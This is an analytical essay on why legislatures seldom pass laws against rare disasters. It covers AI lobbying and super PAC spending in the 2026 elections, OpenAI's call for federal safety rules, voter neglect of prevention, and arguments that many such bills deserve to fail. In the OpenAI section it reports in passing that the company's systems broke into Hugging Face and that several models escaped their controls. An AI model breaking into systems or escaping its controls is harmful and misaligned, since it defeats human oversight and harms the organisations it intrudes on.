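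Both cases also concern laws that passed. Financial companies got changes through Congress even though veto points should have worked against them. The 2000 act avoided many of these obstacles because congressional leaders attached it to a large year-end spending bill. Efforts to block a bill leave less evidence, although the chemical industry's 2002 campaign against plant-security rules is fairly well documented. Legislators sometimes accommodate an industry without being asked. When Democrats wrote Dodd-Frank in 2010, they took care to avoid a fight with community banks and credit unions.

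### Lobbying on AI

Federal lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022 and has grown quickly since. In 2025, 3,570 people reported lobbying on AI at least once, or 26% of all registered federal lobbyists, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* puts the increase over three years at 168%. The Financial Times counted more than 500 organisations that had lobbied on federal AI rules by July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*.

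Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) puts the first quarter of 2026 at more than $53 million, up 36% on a year earlier. The two sources must use different methods, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the record Bloomberg Law reports for the end of that year. AI lobbying revenue is clearly rising, but these figures don't establish how fast.

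The totals also don't show what the lobbyists wanted. According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, software and services companies accounted for only 30% of AI lobbyists, with the rest spread across health care, media, finance, defence and other industries. The count would include lobbyists for a hospital chain that wants Medicare to pay for AI diagnosis or a film studio worried about copyright, though these clients may have no view on catastrophic risk.

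The companies most affected by AI safety bills spend relatively little on lobbying. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $1.2 million. Quartz (2026) reports that both were company records. Yet their combined lobbying spending was less than half of what one AI group spent on a single House primary in New York that summer.

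### AI money in the 2026 elections

That group was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 and wants a national framework to replace what it calls a patchwork of state laws. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million, and that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. These four people, who gave about $50 million in total, are the sort of small, highly motivated group that Olson described.

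The network claimed to have raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's official filing showed $50.3 million. Part of the difference may have gone to affiliated groups, including a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026. One of its affiliates spent more than $8 million against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. The industry's spending may not explain his loss, because Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, spent even more to support him. Truthout puts Public First's spending at $12 million, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts it at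 $15 million.

Much of that opposing money also came from the industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, about half of what the group had raised. Olson's argument would lead one to expect little organised money on the side of a scattered public, and without Anthropic there would have been much less. On this issue a large AI company paid to promote regulation of its own business, so it would be misleading to treat the AI industry as a single opponent. (The money did not divide neatly over policy either. Both networks supported Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission.)

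In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two of its races still uncalled, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so its higher success rate does not show greater influence. Several of its candidates in closer races lost, most prominently Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, for whom the network and a closely linked committee spent more than $4 million. But Democrats did well across the country, so her defeat cannot be attributed to AI either.

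The November races are a limited test because both networks largely stayed out of them. The Intercept analyzed official records and found, as reported by HR NEWS, that the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. The results still show that supporting AI regulation did not end political careers. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both led work on state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

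Frightening legislators may do more to block these bills than defeating them. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group critical of the technology industry, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* that Leading the Future meant to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. If such a threat worked, Leading the Future would not have to spend the money, so there would be little evidence of it in the election results. Researchers could check whether legislators who faced a competitive primary became less willing to sponsor AI bills after Bores lost, compared with colleagues who had no challenger.

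### OpenAI's call for federal rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Anyone who argues that large companies block regulation has to explain why one of the largest asked for it.

In his post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed common tests, independent assessments and compulsory reporting of serious incidents for a "handful" of companies with the most capable models. He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of the bills. It describes the announcement as a reversal, coming soon after OpenAI's systems had broken into the AI company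 Hugging Face.

The change was less sudden than that suggests, because OpenAI had already published a federal plan in June, before the break-in. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the plan's main element as a mandatory government evaluation before a model's release. But the evaluators could not block the release, and if they missed a deadline, the company could go ahead.

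OpenAI may really want stricter regulation. Its models had become more capable and several had escaped their controls, which are ordinary reasons for a company to change its position. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI had also asked California to toughen a law the company once fought, which would add to OpenAI's own obligations. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future's network in September, though he may have had other reasons.

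The endorsements are weak evidence because the California legislature had already passed all four bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them on the day of the announcement, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. One of the two, SB 813, sets up a system for approving independent evaluators but does not itself require developers to hire them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

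Alternatively, OpenAI may want Congress to preempt state laws. Several states had passed AI safety laws by then, so if Congress did nothing, the company would face a growing set of state rules. It could reasonably prefer a single federal law even if it thought all the rules unnecessary. A House draft released in June would both impose safety duties on the largest developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Leading the Future had backed Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the draft, in his primary.

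Stan favours a version of this reading and argues that OpenAI consistently wants a say in writing the rules. Lehane's post can support either view. He encouraged states to keep legislating until Congress acts and hoped Congress would then "codify" what the state laws had in common, but he did not make clear whether stricter ones would survive.

Critics close to the White House suspect that a third motive is to burden smaller competitors. Companies do sometimes support regulation because it hurts their rivals more, as Gould and Van Loo acknowledge. But Lehane asked Congress to exempt start-ups and small developers, and the House draft applied its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The motive is more plausible if the intended targets are companies just over such a threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company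 with $500 million in revenue and 0.04% from one with $50 billion.

A company could have all three motives at once, since its researchers, lobbyists and investors may want different things. But the motives would lead to different reactions to particular bills.

| What OpenAI mainly wants | Strict federal law, state laws stay | Weak federal law, state laws overridden | Strict federal law that also covers small developers |
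|---|---|---|---|
| Safer AI | Supports | Opposes | Probably supports |
| Freedom from state laws | Opposes | Supports | Opposes unless it overrides state laws |
| An advantage over small rivals | Little interest | Little interest | Supports |

The best test would be a strict bill that leaves state laws in force, particularly one that lets evaluators block a release. OpenAI's public support for such a bill would be some evidence, but the amendments its lobbyists request while a committee is still working on the bill would be more revealing. Federal disclosure reports list the bills a company lobbied on but not what it asked for, so much of this evidence would have to come from legislators and their staff.

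OpenAI's motives also affect how much industry opposition can explain. If both OpenAI and Anthropic want a federal law and Congress still does not pass one, the largest developers' resistance to regulation cannot be the whole reason. Smaller companies or the White House might object, or OpenAI and Anthropic might want incompatible laws, one overriding state laws and the other leaving them in place. Each could then help defeat the other's bill while sincerely asking for regulation.

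## The case that voters do not reward prevention

The third explanation is that preventing a rare disaster seldom wins legislators the votes that would let them defy a hostile industry. Voters pay the taxes or higher prices now and may never see the benefit. Political scientists conclude that a rational leader leaves the problem to a successor, according to *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022).

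### Relief and preparedness spending

The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. The estimates allow for national swings and compare each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between counties, such as flood risk or party loyalty, do not distort them.

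Relief spending won votes for the president's party. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there, and across the country each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. The estimate was slightly below zero, and even at the top of its 95% range the same increase would gain only about 0.12 points, so a large reward is unlikely.

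Even relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole community, won the president's party no measurable votes. Voters may be rewarding money they receive rather than objecting to prevention. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward prevention money paid directly to them.

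Healy and Malhotra found little support for several other explanations. Projects that started and finished within one presidential term did no better than longer ones, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the cause. Larger projects, which should be easier to notice, did no better either.

Federal spending fit these incentives. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties where the president's party had done better in the previous election received more relief, but not significantly more preparedness money.

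The imbalance was probably expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood barriers last longer than one cycle, and including later savings, discounted for interest and wear, raises the estimate to about $15.

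Statistical uncertainty in the damage estimate alone gives the $15 figure a 95% range of about $3 to $27, though even $3 is a good return. The figure is also an average, and governments probably fund the most useful projects first, so the next dollar would save less.

A larger difficulty is that the study covers presidents and federal grants, whereas most bills on chemical plants or AI would make companies pay for precautions. The result therefore applies to legislators who vote for regulation only by analogy. Healy and Malhotra also examined Senate elections and again found an effect near zero, but those estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

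### What voters can see in four years

Suppose a government programme costing $0.3 billion a year could halve the 2% yearly chance of the $100 billion accident in the chemical-industry example. It would save an expected $1 billion a year, more than three times its cost.

A president who funds the programme raises the chance that a four-year term passes with no disaster from about 92% (0.98⁴) to about 96% (0.99⁴).

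| What happens during the term | Terms out of 100 | What voters see |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster, and none would have happened anyway | 92 | A cost and a quiet term |
| The programme prevents a disaster | 4 | A cost and a quiet term |
| A disaster happens despite the programme | 4 | A cost and a disaster |

Voters cannot tell the four terms in which the programme saved $100 billion from the 92 in which it made no difference, and they notice the programme only when it appears to have failed.

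Even fifty years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the programme worked, because such a period would have a 61% chance of happening with the programme and a 36% chance without it.

The cost is also hard to see, at less than $1 a year for each American, so a president would lose few votes by paying it. But the president would give up the chance to spend the money on something more popular. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1.2 billion of extra relief over a term would win about 44,000 votes nationwide. About 100 million people voted in the elections they studied, so those extra votes would have changed the result in few of them. The lack of reward from voters probably has more effect on how legislators use their time. A senator with a small staff has little reason to spend two years on a bill that will never appear in a campaign advertisement.

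### Why an honest incumbent may underinvest

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that politicians can spend too little on prevention even when voters are fully rational. In their model, voters do not know politicians' motives. Voters are certain that incumbents underspend on prevention, yet re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

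A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of every 100 politicians are honest and the other 20 want prevention money for private reasons, such as contracts for their friends. Voters can see how much an incumbent spends on prevention but not the motive. They also cannot tell whether the work is any good, because only a disaster would test it.

Suppose all 80 honest incumbents spend little, and ten of the self-serving ones do the same to keep their jobs. The other ten spend heavily because the contracts are worth more to them than another term.

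Of the 100 incumbents, 90 spend little, and 80 of those 90 are honest. A voter who sees low spending therefore knows the incumbent has an 89% chance of being honest. An unknown challenger has only an 80% chance, so the voter keeps the incumbent. Only self-serving incumbents spend heavily, so a voter who sees heavy spending prefers the challenger. Voters re-elect the 90 incumbents who spend little.

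An honest incumbent who learns that the hazard is serious can protect the public by spending more, but voters cannot distinguish her from incumbents who spend more to enrich their friends, so she will probably lose. If she values another term enough, she spends little. Voters know that this is too little, but replacing her would not help, because any challenger would face the same choice.

The result depends on what voters expect. If they expected honest incumbents to spend heavily, heavy spending would no longer be a sign of corruption. But that better outcome is fragile in this example. If five of the 80 honest incumbents spent little while everyone else spent heavily, a heavy spender would have a 79% chance (75 in 95) of being honest, slightly lower than an unknown challenger's. Voters would then start removing heavy spenders, and more honest incumbents would cut back.

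An audit that voters trusted could solve the problem by letting honest incumbents prove they had spent the money well. The argument also fits grants better than regulation. A law requiring chemical companies to install safer equipment gives politicians fewer contracts to hand out, although voters might still suspect a donor had helped write it.

### Risks that nobody remembers

Some voters notice a hazard but distrust spending to prevent it. People may ignore a rare catastrophe altogether, for reasons Wiener (2016) explains in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. His title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can overcome that problem by learning from experience, according to *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, CSER's summary of a lecture he gave on the subject. They cannot learn this way about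 a catastrophe that has never happened.

Wiener describes three causes of neglect. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall examples, and some catastrophes have none (he calls this the unavailability heuristic). Concern also does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, so a disaster that could kill ten million people does not seem a thousand times worse than one that could kill ten thousand. Finally, the threat of lawsuits deters a company less if the disaster would bankrupt it, since it cannot pay more than it has.

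These causes can produce overreaction to familiar dangers and neglect of rare ones. After a memorable accident, the public is often more worried than experts are, and legislators may regulate too much. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security after the attacks of September 2001 may be an example. Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about rare extreme risks. He also warns that a measure against one catastrophe can raise the risk of another. For example, a ban on a type of virus research might prevent a laboratory leak but delay a vaccine.

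Voters share the blame for this neglect with courts and federal agencies. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He also reported in 2022 that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to calculate the value of reducing pandemics. The officials who write such assessments have far more time and information than voters do.

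### Surveys that find support for prevention

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short instead surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

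They also ran a survey experiment about candidates. Respondents imagined a governor seeking re-election who had, or had not, increased spending on prevention or relief. They read that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

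This is good evidence against the idea that voters dislike prevention, and it counts against Gailmard and Patty's prediction that voters will punish prevention spending, since respondents rewarded it. Respondents also did not think the danger of corruption was a particularly strong reason to prefer relief.

The survey is weaker evidence that prevention wins real elections. It told every respondent what the governor had done, but few voters in a real campaign would hear about a flood barrier that no flood had tested. An opponent would also have attacked the tax increase. Gilens and colleagues themselves suggest that voters may not reward prevention because they do not know about it. If so, both studies can be right, because people who are told about prevention prefer it, but voters are usually not told.

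Ballot measures provide a check because they put the question to everyone who votes. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster prevention that state legislatures had placed on general-election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine, or 82%, compared with 75% of legislative referendums on all subjects over a similar period. Eleven referendums are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, but the results are hard to reconcile with general hostility to it.

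One of the 12 prevention measures that Healy and Malhotra identified was California's Proposition 1E of 2006, in which voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control with 64% of the vote. Support was even higher in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Healy and Malhotra point out that the vote came after Hurricane Katrina, which supporters mentioned in their ballot argument, so these voters had recently seen what a flood could do.

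Publicity might help prevention win votes even without a recent disaster. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable in those counties than elsewhere. That effect is suspiciously large for such small grants. Healy and Malhotra call the result only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties.

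Voters also need a way to judge whether a prevention programme is sensible. *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that disaster prevention has no generally recognised experts. Mendelberg replied that such experts exist and that FEMA may be the best-known source of them. If academics who study public opinion disagree about whether these experts exist, most voters are unlikely to know whom to trust.

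Legislators may also misjudge what their voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators mistakenly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. That belief could hold prevention back even if voters would reward it. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Gilens's coauthor Short tells officials to feel "emboldened". He says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is necessary, but most policies would be fairly safe under those conditions.

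### Legislators who act early

Some legislators act before a disaster happens. For example, California and New York enacted AI safety laws before any AI system had caused a catastrophe.

Such laws count only against a strong version of the theory, in which voter indifference stops legislators from acting. Legislators have less reason to attempt prevention when the public does not reward it, but a committed sponsor can still pass a bill that few voters have heard of, provided that nobody powerful objects. Voter indifference therefore explains repeated failure best in combination with the other obstacles. When a bill wins its supporters no votes, a committee chair or an industry group may be able to stop it with little effort.

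### Voters and AI in 2026

In November 2026, AI seemed to have the public attention that prevention usually lacks. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

CBS News (2026) reported from its exit poll that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. By comparison, about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, roughly the same share as for the cost of living, according to its overview of the results (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to choose the most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

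The 56% also includes voters with very different worries. Some may be angry about their electricity bills, some may fear losing their jobs, some may dislike what a chatbot has said to a child, and some may think an advanced AI system could kill large numbers of people. A law requiring safety tests for the most capable models mainly addresses the last of these worries.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% of whom opposed building data centres in their communities. The survey asked opponents to explain their reasons in their own words.

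| Reason for opposing data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Distrust of AI came well behind local and environmental complaints, and it need not involve fear of catastrophe. But the 13% may miss many people who feared an AI catastrophe, because they had little reason to mention it when asked about a nearby data centre. That may also be why jobs and children do not appear among the reported reasons. CBS News did find that the majority of voters who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres, but "harm" could refer to any of these worries.

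Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo. Data centres are large and noisy, and some people already blame them for their household bills, so voters who respond to visible problems would probably support restrictions. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether voters would reward a legislator for reducing the risk of an accident that has not happened.

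It is also unclear how much the issue moved votes between the parties. In the August survey, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. Opposition was still linked to preferring the Democrat after the researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics. But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have come to oppose data centres because Democratic candidates campaigned against them.

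Politicians can respond to much of this concern without addressing catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring report that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres. A senator can support that bill to please voters worried about electricity costs and still ignore every bill on advanced models.

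AI safety bills have a political advantage over bills on hazards like dam failures, because smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, can give voters some of the experience that Wiener thinks they lack. But the pollsters did not ask whether voters connect a break-in at a technology company with a much larger danger.

A better test would adapt the experiment on governors. Respondents would learn that mandatory AI safety tests would raise prices or delay new products, then choose between two candidates who differed only in their vote on the tests. Half of the respondents would also read about a recent AI incident. If supporting the tests won votes only in that half, voters' support for AI safety would depend on what they had recently seen, much as their support for flood control does.

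## The case that many of these bills should fail

Many failed bills were not good ones, though people who blame the rules, industry or voters for their failure usually assume they were. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to a count cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), and hardly anyone would want all of them to become law. A bill against a rare disaster may rest on a weak forecast, set its threshold in the wrong place, or respond to an alarm that will fade within a year. On this view, legislatures are right to stop most such bills.

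### Veto points as a filter

Suppose sponsors introduce 100 bills, of which 20 are sound and 80 are flawed. At each stage, legislators examine the bills and let through 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. With a single stage, 16 sound bills and 32 flawed ones would become law. With five independent stages, about 6.6 sound bills and 0.8 flawed ones would. The legislature would reject two-thirds of the sound bills, but almost nine in ten of the laws it passed would be sound.

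That is a reasonable trade if a bad law is harder to undo than a good bill is to revive. Sponsors can improve a sound bill and reintroduce it in the next Congress, but a repeal has to get past the same veto points as the original law. The trade looks worse if the disaster happens between attempts.

The filter improves the quality of laws only if legislators examine the bills. If half the bills passed each stage regardless of quality, about three of the 100 would become law, and four-fifths of those would be flawed, the same share as at the start.

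Most bills die in committee, where a chair can shelve one without saying why. A chair who gives no reason may still have read the bill and found it hopeless. But the sponsors do not learn what to fix, so the same defect can come back in every later version.

### Laws written after a crisis

The fullest argument that Congress passes bad laws on large risks concerns finance. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that legislators in a financial crisis must be seen to act before anyone knows what caused it. They therefore turn to proposals that advocates had already prepared, often for other problems.

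Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron and other companies with false accounts. It made auditors vouch for each company's internal financial controls. Congress had copied this requirement from a 1991 law on banks, and according to Romano nobody analysed whether it would suit public companies of every size. The act also required independent audit committees. *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005) reports that none of the four studies then available linked such committees to better company performance. Performance is an odd measure for a law against false accounts, but she also finds little support for the claim that the act's requirements would reduce audit failures.

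She makes similar complaints about Dodd-Frank. It required 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. It tried to make derivatives safer by moving trades onto exchanges, but this created new risks for pension funds. It also did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the crisis.

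Congress is slow to correct such mistakes. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement, and eleven to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law on foreign bribery. One reason is veto points, and another is that companies that have paid to comply may like a rule that keeps out new competitors. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, quotes Lloyd Blankfein, who said when he was head of Goldman Sachs that burdensome regulation sometimes acts as "a bit of a moat around our business".

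In the same paper, Romano tests part of her theory on 25 important banking laws enacted between 1927 and 2010. Congress passed ten of them during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Those ten clustered in time more than chance would produce, while the other fifteen did not. The crisis laws were also more complex and increased regulation more, although the effect was considerably weaker for one of the crises. Romano accepts that heavier regulation is not necessarily bad policy, since very large, interconnected banks may need complicated rules. Her claim that crisis laws are worse therefore rests on particular provisions, such as the audit requirement, rather than on the statistics.

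Haste may not be the main problem either. Romano is just as critical of the Basel accords, in which banking regulators from the leading economies agreed how much capital banks must hold. The regulators had technical staff and much less press attention, and they spent six years, from 1998 to 2004, on the second accord. In her account, the accords still encouraged banks around the world to hold the mortgage assets that later collapsed. If experts with that much time made such a large mistake, slowing a legislature down will not reliably improve its laws.

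The laws she criticises also got past every veto point. If legislatures block bills in quiet years, when there is time to study them, and pass them in a panic, then veto points are screening bills at the wrong times. Her evidence is therefore a good argument for writing laws before a crisis, as sponsors of bills against rare disasters usually try to do.

### Expiry dates

Romano proposes making crisis laws expire after five or six years unless Congress re-enacts them. By then people should know more about what caused the crisis and what the law has done. Each law would state how reviewers should judge it, and a panel of independent experts would recommend keeping, changing or repealing it. If the committees did not act on the recommendation by a deadline, it would go to a floor vote automatically.

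Thirty-five state legislatures adopted expiry dates for agencies in the late 1970s, and the resulting reviews closed some agencies but no major ones. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) contrasts Sarbanes-Oxley with the USA Patriot Act, which Congress had passed less than a year earlier in response to the September 11 attacks. Because some of the Patriot Act's most controversial provisions had expiry dates, Congress had to debate them again in a calmer period.

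The law professor John Coffee objects that financial companies would capture the reviews, since the public loses interest after a crisis. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby on these laws, and that a review in Congress would be more open than quiet changes by an agency. Her reply is fairly convincing for finance but weaker for a hazard such as dam failure, where few organised groups would defend the law.

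An expiry date also means supporters of a good law must get it past every veto point again, and they may fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. Federal security rules for chemical plants lapsed this way in 2023.

### New technologies and lost benefits

Alarm about new technology can produce bad bills even without a crisis. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the law professor Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people think about how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. In one experiment he discusses, people would pay not much more to avoid a near-certain electric shock than to avoid a very unlikely one. A legislator whose constituents think this way may vote for a costly rule against a remote danger. (The hazard has to be vivid, so this is compatible with Wiener's point that people ignore catastrophes they cannot picture.)

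Dickinson argues that societies tend to admire a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Church and the Crown censored the printing press. In the 1950s a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a restrictive code to head off regulation. Dickinson warns that early rules can lock in early designs and protect large companies. For example, when Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there.

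He would rely mostly on existing general law. If a self-driving car swerves into another vehicle, courts can ask whether its design was defective or its driver careless. If nobody can tell what went wrong inside the software, courts can make the manufacturer prove that it took enough care, or hold it liable without proof of fault. Judges can settle these questions case by case as they see what goes wrong.

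That approach suits car crashes and libel, which produce many cases and losses that a company can pay. It is much less suited to a rare disaster, because the first case may be the catastrophe and the company may not survive to pay for it. Dickinson's history is also selective. The dangers of comic books were mostly imaginary, but asbestos and leaded petrol were really dangerous, and governments left both on sale for decades.

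In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes a broader case against trying to predict disasters. He distinguishes anticipation, preventing the dangers people foresee, from resilience, the ability to recover from dangers they don't. Money spent preventing the wrong disaster is gone when a different one happens, whereas spare hospital capacity helps in an epidemic, an earthquake or a chemical leak. He accepts anticipation for well-understood dangers. Resilience is little help if the damage is too great to recover from.

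Rules can also cause deaths by delaying something useful. Suppose a compulsory safety test would remove a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100,000 people, but would delay by one year a medical technology that saves 2,000 lives a year. The test would save 1,000 lives on average, but 2,000 people would die because of the delay. The victims of an accident would be on the news, while the 2,000 patients would die of diseases they already had, and their families would never connect the deaths with the test.

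This is a serious objection to any rule that slows a valuable technology, but it depends on the estimates. If the chance of the accident were 3%, the test would save 3,000 lives and be worth the delay. The company selling the technology will also tell legislators how it benefits patients, and the accident's potential victims have no such powerful ally.

### When waiting is better than acting

Legislators who are unsure whether a hazard exists can wait for better evidence. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and would halve a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. If the hazard is real, the rule saves 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year, on average. But if there is only a 50% chance that the hazard is real, the expected saving is $5 million a year, half the cost, and waiting is better.

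At that size of loss, the rule would only break even if the hazard were proved real. There is a clearer reason to wait if the loss is 1,500. The expected saving is then 7.5, which is still below the cost, but it would rise to 15, above the cost, if researchers confirmed the hazard.

If the loss is 4,000, the rule saves an expected 20 a year, twice its cost. Passing it now is better, provided the legislature can repeal it if the hazard turns out not to exist.

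The answer changes if nobody can repeal the rule. Suppose researchers will find out in one year whether the hazard is real, and the rule, once passed, will stay in force until the end of a twenty-year period. Ignoring interest, passing it now gains an average of 10 a year, or 200 in total. Waiting a year and then passing it only if the hazard is real gives a 50% chance of gaining 30 a year for nineteen years, which is worth 285. If the legislature could repeal the rule after a year, passing it now would be worth 295, slightly more than waiting. Expiry dates are useful because they let legislators act early without being stuck with a mistake.

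The case for acting sooner is stronger when a loss can't be undone. If the damage cost 1,000 a year for twenty years instead of 1,000 once, the total would be 20,000, and having the rule for a single year would prevent an expected loss of 100. Even a permanent rule would then be almost as good as waiting a year.

| Total loss | Expected saving per year | Best choice if the rule can be repealed | Best choice if the rule is permanent |
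|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | Wait | Wait |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | Wait | Wait |
| 4,000 | 20 | Act now | Wait |
| 20,000 | 100 | Act now | Nearly even |

The case for waiting also depends on getting the answer soon. With a loss of 4,000, even a permanent rule is better than waiting if the research will take seven years or more.

Legislators learn very little about a rare hazard by letting time pass. If a hazard is real and has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, so ten quiet years would lower the probability that the hazard is real only from 50% to 45%. Legislators learn faster from experiments, safety tests and reports of near misses. A low-cost bill that funds research or requires companies to report accidents may therefore be worth passing even when the full rule is not. A legislature that rejects both is doing little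 to learn about the hazard while it waits.

The example allows for doubt only about whether the hazard is real. Gould and Van Loo note that legislators may also be unsure whether the rule would work. If there were only a 50% chance that it worked, the saving at a loss of 4,000 would fall from 20 to 10, no more than the cost. Opponents can raise such doubts about almost any bill against a rare disaster, including good ones.

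### Whether Congress does too much or too little

Gould and Van Loo agree that excessive regulation is harmful, but they think Congress is more likely to do too little about future risks than too much. They also doubt that strict laws stay strict, because later Congresses weaken them, agencies fail to enforce them, and courts narrow what agencies may do. In 2012, for example, Congress exempted more companies from parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on internal controls.

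Romano thinks eight years is a long time to leave small companies paying for a mistake, while her critics Gould and Van Loo think changes like these show how quickly protection erodes as memories of a crisis fade. Taub (2015) complains in *Regulating in the Light* that financial reform had moved at "a glacial pace" and that the largest banks were bigger than before the 2008 crisis. Both sides could be right if Congress corrects laws mainly when an organised industry asks. Congress would then ease costly provisions somewhat but leave rules that are too weak unchanged.

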